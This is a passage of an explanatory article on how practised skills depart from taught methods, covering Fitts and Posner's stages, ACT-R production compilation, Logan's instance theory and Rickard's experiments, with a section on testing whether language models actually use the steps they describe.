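# How practised skills depart from the method that was taught, in people and in language models

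## What does it mean for a practised skill to depart from its instructions?

Skill acquisition is the process of learning to do a task quickly and reliably through practice. Learners often start by trying to follow steps from a teacher, coach or manual, but with practice, what they do can change from what they were taught. An experienced person may reach right answers by a route that no teacher described, or skip a step that the instructions require, and may still repeat the teacher's account when a beginner asks how the task works. A related question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from text that includes many descriptions of methods.

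Column addition is a convenient example because nearly everyone learned it from a stated rule. To add 614 and 438, the pupil writes one number under the other, starts at the right, adds 4 and 8, writes the 2, carries the 1 and moves left. Anderson (1981), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, needed twelve if-then rules to write out the full method, including one for a column with another row still to add and one for a carry left over after the last column.

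Those steps are the instructed method, which is what the teacher told the learner to do. The executed procedure is the process that produces the answer. An adult adding the same two numbers at a shop counter might go through the school steps, or might add 400 to 614, then add 40 and take away 2. Both routes end at 1,052, so an onlooker who sees only the answer can't tell which one the adult took. The explanation is what the adult says when somebody asks. "Start from the right and carry the one" is a fair reply to "How do you add two numbers?", which is about the task in general. The same reply to "How did you get 1,052?" would be false if the adult took the second route, because that question is about one particular answer.

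### Facts and ways of acting

Psychologists distinguish two ways of knowing a method. Declarative knowledge consists of facts that a person can state but must retrieve and interpret before using. Procedural knowledge consists of ways of acting that don't require that retrieval. Anderson gave the example of certain telephone numbers that some people, himself included, know as a procedure for dialling and not as a fact.

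Anderson also argued that learning should start with facts. Suppose an adult tells a gullible child, "If you want something then you can assume it has happened." If the child stores the sentence as a fact, they can later discover that it is a lie and mark it as one. If the child learned it directly as a procedure, they would never try to get anything, because they would assume they had already succeeded. Facts are easier to reject than procedures, because a procedure controls behaviour without being inspected first. A person can therefore know a fact and a procedure for the same task that disagree. For example, someone may remember the school rule for addition correctly but add in some other way.

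### The stages of Fitts and Posner

The idea that learning has phases is old. In 1899 Bryan and Harter reported that trainee telegraphists improved for three or four months, stopped improving for about two, and then improved again (recounted in *Process in Skill Acquisition*, Langan-Fox, Armstrong and colleagues, 2002). Most later writers use the version that the psychologist Paul Fitts set out in 1964, and again with Michael Posner in 1967, which has cognitive, associative and autonomous stages.

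In the cognitive stage, the learner is working out what the task demands. Performance is slow and prone to error, and the learner attends to each step. Some learners talk themselves through the task, aloud or silently, rehearsing the information they need for the next step. This is called verbal mediation, and Wulf notes in *Learning process when acquiring motor skills similar for all individuals* that it is why the researcher Adams called the cognitive stage the verbal stage.

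Performance becomes smoother in the associative stage. In Anderson's summary of Fitts, learners gradually detect and remove the errors in their first understanding of the skill and stop relying on verbal mediation. Parts of the skill now run automatically, which frees attention for other things. By the autonomous stage, learners make few errors and the skill needs little or no attention. *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities* (Ackerman, 1989) points out that people can often do a second task at the same time. Improvement continues, often indefinitely, but each further hour of practice adds less. *Production Compilation* (Taatgen and Lee) describes Anderson's own theory as treating the whole sequence as a shift from declarative to procedural knowledge.

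This description is coarse, as its critics have said. *C-SMB 2.0*, which presents a theory of how people learn sequences of key presses, calls the classic model a loose interpretation of everyday observations and of data on aimed movements. Langan-Fox and colleagues regard stage theories in general as fairly crude attempts to describe something that changes constantly. Coker, writing for people who teach movement skills, warns that each stage blends into the next, and that a footballer can be highly skilled at dribbling but a novice at heading the ball. Practice also doesn't guarantee that a learner will reach the last stage. According to Ackerman, a task that makes inconsistent demands on the learner slows or prevents the development of automatic performance.

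Fitts's theory holds that learners stop rehearsing the instruction, but it doesn't address whether the instruction still describes what they do. One of Anderson's transcripts suggests that an instruction can remain accurate after a learner stops rehearsing it. A student was learning the side-angle-side postulate, by which two triangles are congruent (identical in shape and size) if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed it, the student reread the postulate, lost track, and hunted for each side and angle in turn, with long pauses. After four more problems, the student named the postulate almost at once and recited none of it. Anderson took the silence as evidence that the student no longer called the stated postulate to mind, and thought the student now seemed to match it to the diagram in a single step. If so, the postulate still accurately describes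 what the student checks.

But the student also said they would "take a guess at what I am supposed to do" and that there were only two candidates. Someone who picks a postulate by elimination, based on what the exercise seems to require, is using a method the textbook never taught. The transcript fits either reading, and the absence of talk doesn't show which is right.

### What practice can do to a method

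Practice could change how a pupil does column addition in at least four ways. The pupil might follow the same steps in the same order, but faster. Steps might merge, so that adding 4 and 8, writing the 2 and carrying the 1 become a single step. Another method might replace the steps, as when the pupil remembers that 25 and 25 make 50. Or the pupil's written work might start to break the teacher's rule, for example by leaving out carries that the teacher wants written down.

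Timing alone can't distinguish these departures, since all of them save time. UC Irvine's *Phases of Learning* (2017), the abstract of a talk, sorts theories of practice by how far they attribute the gain in speed to different mental processes or to more efficient ones, and notes that researchers have struggled to identify when people shift from computing an answer to retrieving it. Some theorists make the change of method part of the stages themselves. *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* summarises a computer model, made by Tenison and colleagues, of people solving numerical problems. The simulated person calculates the answer in the cognitive stage, recalls it in the associative stage, and in the autonomous stage recognises the problem and responds with an automatic hand movement. The model predicted both the behaviour and the brain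 responses of human participants. On this account, anyone who has reached the associative stage has already stopped using the taught calculation. Fitts's description, as Anderson gives it, is compatible with a learner using the same steps throughout.

Drift is a change during practice or training in which a person or model stops following the method they were taught. Doing the same steps faster is therefore not drift. Merging steps is a borderline case that depends on how finely the instruction divides the task. A person who adds a column and carries in one act still uses the carry, so the school rule still describes what they do, though in more detail than necessary. A procedure has drifted once it produces the answer without using a result that the instruction calls for.

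Drift is a method change if the answers are still correct by the rule, and a rule violation if the answers or actions no longer meet the instruction's requirements. Telling the two apart depends on knowing what the instruction required. For example, suppose a student remembers that 25 and 25 make 50 instead of working it out. This is a method change if only the total matters, but a violation if the teacher asked for written working and the student wrote none.

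A habit that at first changes only how someone reaches a decision can lead them to break a rule when circumstances change. Taatgen and Lee give a hypothetical example from a simplified air traffic control game, in which wind speed and ground conditions determine how long a runway each type of plane needs. A player lands a DC-10 on the short runway, remembers the success and comes to send every DC-10 there. While conditions permit this, each landing still earns 50 points, and only the way the player reaches the decision has changed. When conditions don't permit it, the same habit breaks a rule of the game and the player loses 10 points.

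On real roads, mistakes are penalised less reliably. Duncan, Williams and Brown (1991), in *Components of driving skill*, used an instrumented car in normal traffic to compare trained experts, ordinary experienced drivers and novices. In steering path and speed of manoeuvres, the experienced drivers resembled the experts and the novices did worse. In mirror checking, braking into junctions and distance to the car in front, the experienced drivers often did worst, and the novices sometimes resembled the experts. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the stages, in which errors only decline. Duncan and colleagues suggested that where feedback is poor, a skill may fail to improve, or may even deteriorate once lessons end. Drivers see the effect of a clumsy turn of the wheel at once, but they can skip mirror checks many times without consequence.

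Duncan and colleagues compared different people rather than following the same drivers from their lessons into later life, so the result doesn't by itself establish drift. The experienced drivers may once have checked their mirrors as the novices did and then stopped, or they may have had worse lessons.

The definition requires change over time to exclude mismatches that were present from the start, which are common. Another of Anderson's geometry students had to justify the line RO + ON = ON + NY. The student cited the rule that if a = b and b = c, then a = c, because its letters lined up in order with the terms of the line if a plus sign could stand where the rule has an equals sign. The lessons so far had not covered how to match a rule to a line. This student never followed the instructed method and so could not drift from it. To show drift, a researcher needs evidence that the learner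 once followed the method, and later evidence that the learner no longer does.

### Language models in outline

A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next token in a text is. A token is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The result depends on the model's weights, typically billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use the model. As the model processes a text, each layer of the network uses its weights to compute intermediate numbers called activations, which vary with the text.

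To set a model's weights, a training program runs the model on text from books, websites and computer code, compares its predictions with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen set of texts or tasks. They may supply answers for the model to imitate, or let it write its own and adjust the weights in favour of the answers that score well. Fine-tuning on many problems of one type is the nearest thing a model has to practice. It has an advantage over human practice for research, because developers can save the weights before, during and after, and test each saved version on the same problems.

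An instruction can reach a model through its training text or through the prompt, which is the text the model receives at the time of use. If a user writes "add the columns from right to left and show each carry" in the prompt, the model has the instruction in its input while it writes, much as a cook has the recipe open on the counter. This does not change the model's weights. An instruction in the training text remains only as an effect on the weights. A model trained on many arithmetic lessons may recite the steps of column addition flawlessly and also give correct sums, but this does not prove that it computes the sums by those steps. If it never did, the mismatch is like that of the geometry student, and the skill has not drifted from the method.

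Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before their answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use these steps to reach the answer. When adding long numbers, for example, it can write down a carry and use it in the next column. But the steps may not affect the answer if the network computes it within its activations and would have given the same answer whatever steps it wrote. Researchers can test this by altering a written step and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

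Researchers have to infer the procedure a person uses from response times, errors, brain scans and what the person says. With a model whose weights they hold, they can also examine the activations. They commonly use a probe, a small statistical model that they train to read some quantity from the activations, such as whether the units column produces a carry. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and watch the output. For example, the units column produces a carry in 614 + 438 but not in 614 + 433. The researcher copies the activations that seem to hold the carry from the first calculation into the second. If the model uses a carry as the school method does, its answer to 614 + 433 should change from 1,047 to 1,057. If the answer stays at 1,047, either the model adds in some other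 way or the researcher copied the wrong activations.

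## How does ACT-R turn an instruction into an automatic procedure?

ACT-R is a theory of human thought written as a computer program. The psychologist John Anderson published the first version, ACT, in 1976, and he and his colleagues have revised it several times since. In both ACT*, the 1983 version, and the ACT-R of the early 2000s, a simulated learner starts a new task by retrieving stored instructions and eventually acts without them. Researchers can compare the simulated learner's times and errors with those of human learners and inspect the rules it has formed.

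### Production rules

ACT-R stores procedural knowledge as production rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action. Anderson and Schunn (2000), in *Implications of the ACT-R Learning Theory*, give an example from column addition. When the goal is to add two digits in a column and memory supplies their sum, the rule sets a subgoal to write that sum in the column. An action can be physical, such as pressing a key, or mental, such as setting a subgoal or requesting a fact from memory.

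A rule's conditions refer to working memory, which is the small amount of information a person has in mind at one time, including the current goal. A fact in long-term memory affects behaviour only after a rule retrieves it into working memory. Only one rule applies at a time. In models of human behaviour, selecting and applying a rule takes about 50 milliseconds, according to Laird (2022), *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*. Retrieving a fact takes longer and sometimes fails, so a method that needs many retrievals is slow and prone to error.

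Some rules apply in any subject. One is to find a similar problem that has already been solved and use it as a template, as people do when they fill in a tax form by following last year's. Other rules apply in only one subject. In the programming language LISP, for example, one rule is to use the command CAR to get the first element of a list. Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, asked how a learner who starts with only general rules acquires specific ones.

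### Compiling facts into rules

Anderson's answer in ACT* was knowledge compilation. A beginner stores the instruction as facts, and general rules work out what to do with them, which is slow but flexible. For example, a textbook defines supplementary angles as two angles whose measures add up to 180 degrees. In *Acquisition of Problem-Solving Skill*, Anderson, Greeno and colleagues (1980) wrote out six rules that a student could derive from that sentence, including one that calculates an angle from its partner and one that sets a subgoal in a proof. The student stores the sentence, and practice creates rules only for the uses that come up. Anderson and his colleagues thought it unreasonable to suppose that a student prepares for all these uses while reading the definition.

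Two processes create those rules. Composition merges rules that apply one after another, and proceduralization builds retrieved facts into a rule so that they no longer have to be retrieved. Anderson illustrated both with dialling a telephone number. A beginner has one rule for dialling the first digit of any number and another for dialling the next digit. Composition merges them into a rule that dials the first two digits together, though the caller must still have the number in mind. If the caller often rings Mary, on 432-2815, proceduralization puts her digits into the rule, which becomes "if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3". Further rounds produce a rule that dials all seven digits without retrieving the number.

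Composition has an exact definition. Suppose that the rules "if C1 then A1" and "if C2 then A2" apply in succession. The merged rule is:

IF C1 and (C2 − A1) THEN (A1 − G(C2)) and A2

Here C2 − A1 stands for the second rule's conditions, minus any that the first rule brought about. A1 − G(C2) stands for the first rule's actions, minus any goals that it set and the second rule fulfilled. In the telephone example, the second rule has the condition that the caller has just dialled a digit. The first rule makes this true, so the merged rule omits the condition.

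If the program merged every pair of successive rules, it could form rules with irrelevant conditions. Anderson imagined a child who hears the teacher's footsteps in the middle of a sum. The program could then form an addition rule that applied only when someone was walking down the aisle. He therefore proposed merging only rules linked by a goal, even if an unrelated rule comes between them.

### A student defines FIRST

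Anderson's main worked example is a student, BR, who had spent about five hours with LISP and had just read a textbook's instructions for defining new commands, which LISP calls functions. Her exercise was to define a function called FIRST that returns the first element of a list. The existing command CAR already does this, so the only difficulty was the form of the definition. She had a general template and an example that converts Fahrenheit to centigrade:

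```
(DEFUN F-TO-C (TEMP)
  (QUOTIENT (DIFFERENCE TEMP 32) 1.8))
```

BR wrote DEFUN, the command that starts a definition, and then the name FIRST. The next item in the template was the parameters, and she had no idea what those were. In the example she saw TEMP, the quantity to convert, in parentheses after the function's name, so she put LIST1 in the same place. She knew to write CAR next, and then had to specify what it would work on. The example had parentheses around the expression after QUOTIENT, so she wrote (CAR (LIST1)).

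This was a mistake. The example needs those parentheses because DIFFERENCE is itself a command, whereas LIST1 is only a name. LISP treated LIST1 as an undefined command and returned an error. BR added a quotation mark, which had cured similar errors before, and the function then returned the word LIST1 instead of the first element. After some more work she arrived at the right definition:

```
(DEFUN FIRST (LIST1) (CAR LIST1))
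```

Anderson's group watched 38 students solve the same problem with a computer tutor, and more than half put LIST1 in parentheses, as BR had. People with no LISP experience tended to make the same mistake when given the template, the example and an explanation of CAR. Anderson concluded that the students were working mostly by analogy with the example rather than from a detailed understanding of the language.

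A simulation of BR formed two new rules from her solution. One covers the outline of a definition: for a function of one variable, write DEFUN, the function's name and the variable in parentheses, and then work out the code for what the function calculates. The other covers the step that gave her trouble: if a command has to work on one of the function's variables, write the variable's name. Neither rule includes the template or the temperature example, and the rule about variables doesn't include an explanation of why parentheses would be wrong there, although BR had spent most of her effort on that point.

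The students then defined SECOND, which returns the second element of a list. This is a more complex function, but it needs the same outline and the same way of naming a variable. The medians were:

| Part of the definition | Errors in FIRST | Errors in SECOND | Time in FIRST | Time in SECOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 2 | 0 | 237 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Naming the variable | 3 | 0 | 96 seconds | 26 seconds |

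The theory predicts these large gains from one problem, but the students also had a better example to copy by then. Their own definition of FIRST was much more like SECOND than a temperature conversion was, so a student who had compiled nothing and copied again would also have improved.

Other experiments separate these explanations better. McKendree and Anderson had people work out the results of pairs of LISP commands over four days. Some pairs came up three times as often as others, but the individual commands came up equally often. People took 6.55 seconds on average for the common pairs and 8.61 for the rare ones. The commands had new material to work on each time, so people could not have remembered the answers. They seem to have learned something about the pair itself, as composition predicts.

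Over the four days, the same people's accuracy in working out the results of LISP commands rose from 58% to 85%, but their accuracy in writing a command to produce a given result rose only from 71% to 74%. Both tasks depend on the same facts about LISP, which suggests that practice built rules for using those facts to work out results but did little to improve their use in writing commands.

Singley and Anderson looked for signs that people stop consulting the instructions as they become practised. Their participants edited text on a computer while listening to facts they had to memorise. At first they had particular trouble memorising facts about an imaginary text editor, presumably because they were also thinking about the instructions for the real one. This trouble lessened with practice, while memory for unrelated facts did not improve. Anderson took this as a sign that the participants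 no longer needed to hold the editor's instructions in mind.

### Why Anderson dropped the mechanism

Anderson abandoned knowledge compilation in a 1998 book with Christian Lebiere. According to Taatgen and Lee, he did so because the empirical evidence was too thin and the mechanism had too many opportunities to learn faulty rules. Some learned rules sent the program into an endless loop, and others made it stop before it had finished. The merged rules also kept growing, until checking their conditions took too much computation.

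ACT* could also turn a few rules for adding three numbers into one general rule that added any three numbers in a single step. Taatgen and Lee point out that people generally can't do this, even with extensive practice.

In the 1990s version of ACT-R, new rules come from analogy. A learner with a goal finds a solved example, works out the principle behind it and stores it as a rule. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) write, in terms close to those of the older theory, that general rules develop with practice and the learner no longer consults the example.

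Under this account, much depends on how the learner understands the example. A child who sees 8 − 3 = 5 in a column might correctly conclude that one takes the bottom number from the top, but might equally conclude that one takes the smaller number from the larger, which works here but fails when the smaller number is on top. A child who draws the second conclusion has misunderstood the method from the start rather than drifted from it. Anderson and Schunn use this case to show how a correct example can produce a faulty rule.

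### Production compilation

Niels Taatgen and Anderson introduced a replacement, production compilation, in 2002. It combines composition and proceduralization in a single step, and allows no rule to involve more than one retrieval from declarative memory. When one rule requests a fact and the next rule uses it, the program can merge the two by removing the request and writing the fact into the new rule. The new rule is more specific than the two it came from.

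Taatgen and Lee demonstrate this with three rules for adding three numbers:

- Rule 1 asks memory for the sum of the first two numbers.
- Rule 2 takes that sum and asks memory for the total of it and the third number.
- Rule 3 gives the total as the answer.

Suppose the numbers are 1, 2 and 3. Merging Rules 1 and 2 produces a rule for problems that begin with 1 and 2, which immediately requests the sum of 3 and the third number. Merging Rules 2 and 3 produces a rule that gives the answer 6 if the first two numbers add up to 3 and the third number is 3. Merging either of these with the remaining original rule produces a rule that gives the answer 6 whenever the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3.

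This last rule contains no addition. If a teacher told the pupil to add the first two numbers and then add the third, the pupil used to find the intermediate sum, 3, on the way to 6, and now does not. The answer is still right, so this is a method change, and production compilation has brought it about simply by working as designed. It affects only problems that the pupil meets often. Taatgen and Lee suggest that people probably learn the sum of 1, 2 and 3 in this way but not that of 9, 3 and 4, for which the pupil would still go through the taught steps. (Instance theory, a rival account, explains such answers as memories of past cases.)

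### From an instruction to an eye movement

Taatgen and Lee's larger test was a simplified air traffic control game, which is also the source of their DC-10 example. A plane joins the queue about every seven seconds. The player moves planes through three holding levels and can land them only from Hold Level 1. Each plane occupies a runway for 15 seconds, and the player loses 100 points for letting a plane run out of fuel.

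The simulated player starts with two facts: the instruction for landing a plane is to attend to Hold Level 1, and Hold Level 1 is at the bottom left of the screen. Three general rules use these facts. The first retrieves the next instruction for the current task. If that instruction is to attend to some place, the second retrieves the location of that place, and the third moves the eyes there. With practice, production compilation merges the three rules and two facts into a single rule that no longer mentions Hold Level 1: if you have to land a plane, move your eyes to the bottom left of the screen.

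Another compiled rule presses the Enter key to select a plane and moves the eyes to the wind display at the same time. The original instructions list these as two separate steps. The player still does both and still uses the wind direction to choose a runway, so the rule speeds up the instructed method and is not an example of drift.

Taatgen and Lee compared the model with 65 college students over ten ten-minute trials. They measured the fit with r², which is 1 when two sets of results rise and fall exactly together. It was 0.97 for the number of planes landed, 0.98 for the time taken to land a plane and 0.87 for the timing of individual keystrokes. At first the model landed more planes than the students, probably because it began with a complete set of instructions and already knew where everything was on the screen. It also took longer to move planes between levels, because it checked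 for a possible landing before every move. The results show that compilation can produce a realistic rate of improvement in a fairly complicated task. They are weaker evidence that the students were compiling rules, because performance improves along a similar curve in almost any skill and many theories predict that curve.

The model also changed its strategy without being programmed to. At first it took one plane from the queue, landed it, and went back for the next. Later it kept Hold Level 1 stocked with planes and landed them as runways became free. It was still following the same instructions, but had become fast enough to fetch planes more quickly than it could land them. An observer who saw a player make this change could easily think the player had switched methods.

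### How a new rule takes over

A newly compiled rule does not replace the old ones straight away. Each rule in ACT-R has a utility, a running estimate of how well it serves the goal, given its chance of success and the time it takes. When several rules fit the situation, the program normally uses the one with the highest utility, but random noise sometimes leads it to choose another.

Laird explains that a new rule starts with a low utility, so the program keeps choosing the pair of rules it was compiled from. Each time the pair applies, the program compiles the same rule again, which raises the rule's utility. After enough repetitions, the program chooses the new rule over the pair, though the original rules remain available.

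The number of uses a rule needs before it becomes reliable seems to vary a good deal. Anderson and Schunn cite experiments in which it took as many as 40, but the LISP students improved sharply after a single problem. The two results are easier to reconcile if the students improved by copying from a better example.

Soar, another computer architecture for simulating thought, has a similar mechanism called chunking. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) defines it as a mechanism that acquires rules from goal-based experience. When Soar has no rule for what to do next, or can't choose between several, it sets a subgoal to resolve the difficulty. Once it succeeds, it stores a new rule that summarises the reasoning behind the result, so that next time it can go directly to that result. ACT-R merges two rules at a time, but a Soar rule can summarise any number of steps, and Soar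 needs to learn it only once. This is useful for building capable programs but seems less like how people learn. Laird reports that to match human learning closely, researchers had to modify Soar so that it learned a rule several times before using it. Taatgen and Lee add that chunking sometimes produced rules that were too general.

### Where a compiled rule can depart from the instruction

In 1981 Anderson argued that compilation is fairly safe. It works only on sequences of steps that have already succeeded, so it should speed up behaviour without changing it much. But he also described ways it could change behaviour.

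One drawback of compilation is that it can remove checks. A person working from written instructions that include pulling a lever can stop to consider whether pulling it would do any harm in the present situation. Once the whole procedure has become a single sequence, many of those checks are gone. Anderson thought this might be why compilation is gradual, since people who still interpret the instructions for part of the task have a chance to notice that a check is missing. He linked this to the folk wisdom that pilots make most of their errors at a stage between novice and expert, but he gave no data for it.

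A compiled rule can also leave out the reason for a step. The air traffic player looks at the bottom left of the screen because Hold Level 1 is there, but the compiled rule includes only the location. If the designers moved Hold Level 1 to the top right and told the player, the instruction to attend to Hold Level 1 would still be correct, but the compiled rule would direct the player's eyes to the bottom left. In this game the mistake would soon waste time, the rule's utility would fall, and ACT-R would go back to selecting the slower rules that retrieve the location. If a mistake has no visible consequence, as when a driver skips a mirror check on an empty road, nothing would lower the rule's utility.

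Compilation can also change which of two known methods a person chooses. In experiments by Luchins, students proved several pairs of angles equal by first proving that two triangles were congruent. They then kept using this method on a problem with a much simpler proof, which students without the practice were much more likely to find. ACT* normally prefers the rule with the more specific condition, which at first favours the simple proof. But once the steps of the longer proof merge into one rule, its condition is equally specific, and recent practice has made it stronger. Anderson noted that half a dozen problems were enough to produce the effect. He regarded it as an occasional drawback of a useful habit, since methods that have worked recently are usually worth trying again.

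What learners compile also depends on what they did, which may differ from what the teacher intended. Anderson warned against giving students the correct answer when telling them they have made an error. Students who copy the answer will compile a procedure for copying, and will get better at copying instead of solving the problem.

The habit of sending every DC-10 to the short runway goes further, because it conflicts with a stated instruction. Taatgen and Lee derive it from two general rules. When a decision is needed, one rule retrieves a similar experience that turned out well, and the other repeats the action taken then. Production compilation can combine both rules with the memory of one successful landing to form a new rule: if you have to land a DC-10, land it on the short runway. The new rule doesn't check the weather or the state of the runway.

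Taatgen and Lee reply that the error comes from the strategy of relying on old experiences, not from production compilation. They are right, because a player who retrieved the same memory and acted on it would break the rule without having compiled anything. Compilation can also preserve a restriction. An earlier model by Taatgen stored illegal combinations of weather, plane and runway in memory, and compiled rules for avoiding them.

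But compilation still contributes to the error. As long as the player has to search memory before each landing, they might recall a different case, such as a failed landing on a wet runway. The compiled rule skips the search and so removes that opportunity. Relying on past experience creates the error, and compilation makes it quicker and more regular, at least until penalties reduce the rule's utility. The DC-10 case illustrates what the mechanism permits, but it doesn't show how often people drift in this way. The model that Taatgen and Lee compared with the students did not learn from past landings, so its good fit is not evidence about this kind of error.

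### Why the instruction can still be recited

Compilation adds a rule to procedural memory and leaves declarative memory unchanged. The player who looks straight at the bottom left of the screen still has the stored fact that landing a plane begins with Hold Level 1. Laird notes that ACT-R and Soar have no explicit mechanism for forgetting such facts. So a practised person should still be able to recite an instruction that their procedure no longer uses. This is an inference from the architecture's design, not an experimental result.

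The inference has a limit, because a fact can become too weak to retrieve. Every fact has a base-level activation, which depends on how often and how recently it has come up. Anderson and Schunn give the equation:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here each t is the time since one of the n occasions on which the person encountered the fact, and d sets how fast the effect of an encounter fades. If d is 0.5, time is measured in days, and the player has used an instruction twice, four days ago and one day ago, its activation is ln(1 + 0.5), or about 0.41. If compiled rules then take over and the player doesn't think about the instruction for another 96 days, its activation falls to about −1.60, and the player may be unable to recall it. If they do manage to recite it to a beginner, a day later its activation is back up to about 0.18.

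So a skilled person who never has to explain the task might forget the instruction but keep the skill, like people who can dial a telephone number but can't say what it is. Someone who teaches the task would remember the instruction by repeating it, even if they no longer followed it themselves.

Some of Anderson's geometry students sometimes used a postulate about congruent line segments when the problem was about the segments' measured lengths. When asked, they could explain why this was wrong. Anderson attributed these slips to a momentary loss of information from working memory, which allowed the wrong production rule to apply. The slips show that people can break a rule they can explain correctly, although with this cause they are not cases of drift.

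The students could correct themselves because they could see the mistake on the page. A change in the procedure itself would be harder to notice. Anderson wrote that he and his colleagues had never observed anyone report that their production rules were compiling or growing stronger. If people are unaware of this process, someone asked how they do a task may have to rely mostly on the facts they can still retrieve, which may include the original instruction.

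## Does practice replace the taught steps with shortcuts and remembered answers?

Production compilation changes a method by building new rules. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, argued that a method can change even if the rules don't, because people remember answers they have already worked out. A child who adds 5 and 3 by counting will eventually give the answer from memory, but will still be able to add by counting, even as an adult.

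### A race between counting and remembering

Logan assumed that a beginner starts with an algorithm, a general method that is slow but works for any problem of that kind. Each time the beginner attends to a problem, memory retrieves earlier encounters with it and stores the new one as a separate exemplar, which includes the person's goal, the problem and the answer. In his theory, someone who has solved 5 + 3 twenty times has twenty exemplars of it, whereas other theories propose a single association that grows stronger.

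When the problem comes up again, the person starts running the algorithm and recalling exemplars at the same moment, and gives whichever answer arrives first. Recall times vary, so the more exemplars there are, the more likely it is that at least one is recalled quickly. Suppose each exemplar has a 0.1 chance of being recalled before the algorithm finishes, independently of the others. With n exemplars, the algorithm finishes first with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.9 for one exemplar, about 0.35 for ten and about 0.12 for twenty. With many exemplars, the person therefore seldom answers by counting, even though counting has not slowed down.

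This formula is a simplification because it ignores the fact that all the exemplars race against the same run of the algorithm. If the person happens to count quickly, every exemplar is more likely to lose, so the algorithm keeps winning for longer than the formula predicts. In Logan's simulations of races between algorithms and memories of various speeds, the algorithm won on average 21% of the time on the 16th presentation of a problem and 16% on the 32nd. The formula gives about 21% and 4%.

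The race also predicts how quickly people should improve. The time T to solve a problem for the Nth time should be roughly:

T = a + bN⁻ᶜ

Here a is the time that no amount of practice can remove, b is the time that practice can save, and c sets the rate of learning. The gains shrink because once memory holds one fast exemplar, a new one is rarely faster. Psychologists call this curve the power law of practice, and many theories of skill predict it. Logan's theory also predicts that the standard deviation of a person's times shrinks with the same exponent c, which no rival theory predicted.

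The main slow, effortful task Logan tested was alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. Few people know the answers beforehand, so they count through the alphabet, from A to B to C. At first, each step takes 400 to 500 milliseconds. He combined ten letters with the numbers 2 to 5 in true and false equations, making 80 problems. Participants saw each problem 72 times over 12 sessions.

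For true equations that add 2, the fitted curve has a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 milliseconds and c = 0.317. It gives times of about 2.4 seconds on the first presentation, 1.4 on the ninth and 0.9 on the 72nd, so about two thirds of the drop happens by the ninth presentation.

By the 12th session, people took almost as long to add 2 as to add 5, which is hard to explain if they were still counting, only faster. In a 13th session, they worked with letters from the half of the alphabet they had not practised. Their times rose sharply, and each count again took about 400 milliseconds. Practice had barely improved their counting, because they had learned to remember the answers to particular problems instead of counting.

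The equations that added 5 didn't fit the theory as well. After about 24 presentations, people suddenly began to learn them faster, which wouldn't happen if memories piled up automatically. Logan pointed out that the rival theories didn't predict this change either. Several participants said they had set out to memorise these problems because they were the hardest, so some people evidently stopped counting on purpose. Logan, who had tried the task himself, remembered A + 5 = F by thinking of the psychologist A. F. Sanders.

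Another experiment tested whether memory stores each encounter with an item separately. One group always decided whether strings of letters were words. Another group decided whether a string was a word on one occasion and whether it was pronounceable on the next. The group that alternated gained less speed from repetition but was just as good at estimating how often each string had appeared. Its members apparently had the memories but could make less use of them, because many held the answer to the other question.

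### Choosing one route at a time

Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, accepted that people move from calculating to remembering but argued that they can't do both at once. Mental calculation is itself a series of retrievals, such as recalling that 17 − 4 is 13, and in Rickard's theory a person can complete only one retrieval at a time, so recalling the whole answer competes with recalling the first step of the calculation. The stronger retrieval suppresses the other, and the person finishes the problem that way. Practice strengthens a single link between problem and answer, so people increasingly remember the answer instead of calculating it.

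If people choose in this way, their average time in any round of practice is a mixture:

average time = p × calculation time + (1 − p) × recall time

Here p is the share of problems they calculate. Calculation and recall may each follow a power curve, but their average generally will not while p is falling.

Rickard tested this with an invented operation. To find 4 # 17, a participant subtracts 4 from 17 to get 13, adds 1 to get 14, and adds that to 17 to get 31. Eighteen people learned this method, along with a similar one for problems with a gap in the middle, such as 4 # __ = 31. They then practised 12 problems 90 times each over five sessions. After a third of the problems, they reported whether they had used the taught method, remembered the answer or done something else.

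By about the 60th round, participants reported remembering nearly every answer. For 41% of the problems, they reported calculating the answer up to some point and never again after that. The average times clearly did not follow a power curve, but when Rickard separated the calculated answers from the remembered ones, the times for each set followed their own power curve.

One other participant reported calculating almost throughout. This person was among the fastest of the 19 at the start and the slowest at the end, but still improved along a smooth power curve, getting faster at the taught steps without departing from them. Evidently, repetition doesn't make everyone abandon a method, even when doing so would save time.

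The results don't settle how the switch happens. Rickard had to rely on what participants said about their methods, and his theory's curves had nine adjustable numbers, while the instance theory's had five. The shape of learning curves is also weaker evidence than it seemed in the 1990s. According to Anglim (2011), Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort concluded in 2000 that the power law was a product of averaging, and that an exponential curve tended to fit individuals better. The clean switches are harder to explain as a pure race, but Logan had allowed that people might at some point decide to trust memory and give up the algorithm, which would look much like what Rickard observed.

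Both theories predict that people will return to the algorithm when a problem is unfamiliar, because they have no answer to remember. After the last practice session, Rickard mixed new problems with the practised ones. Participants reported calculating most of the new problems, and got 28% of them wrong, compared with 2% of the practised ones. They got 25% wrong when a practised problem appeared in its other form. For example, someone who had learned 4 # 17 = 31 generally had to calculate again to fill the gap in 4 # __ = 31.

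Participants had made errors on only 11% of problems in the first session, when they had a sheet of worked examples beside them. So they could still use the taught method, but perhaps not as well as before. The comparison is rough, since the 11% figure covers nine rounds of the same 12 problems. Participants also went back to calculating some of the practised problems during the test, which suggests that the surrounding problems influence which method people use.

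### Examples, rules and remembered answers

According to 1990s versions of ACT-R, people learning a skill start from examples and move to general rules. Instance theory describes a shift from a general method to remembered examples. In *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) looked for both changes in the same people.

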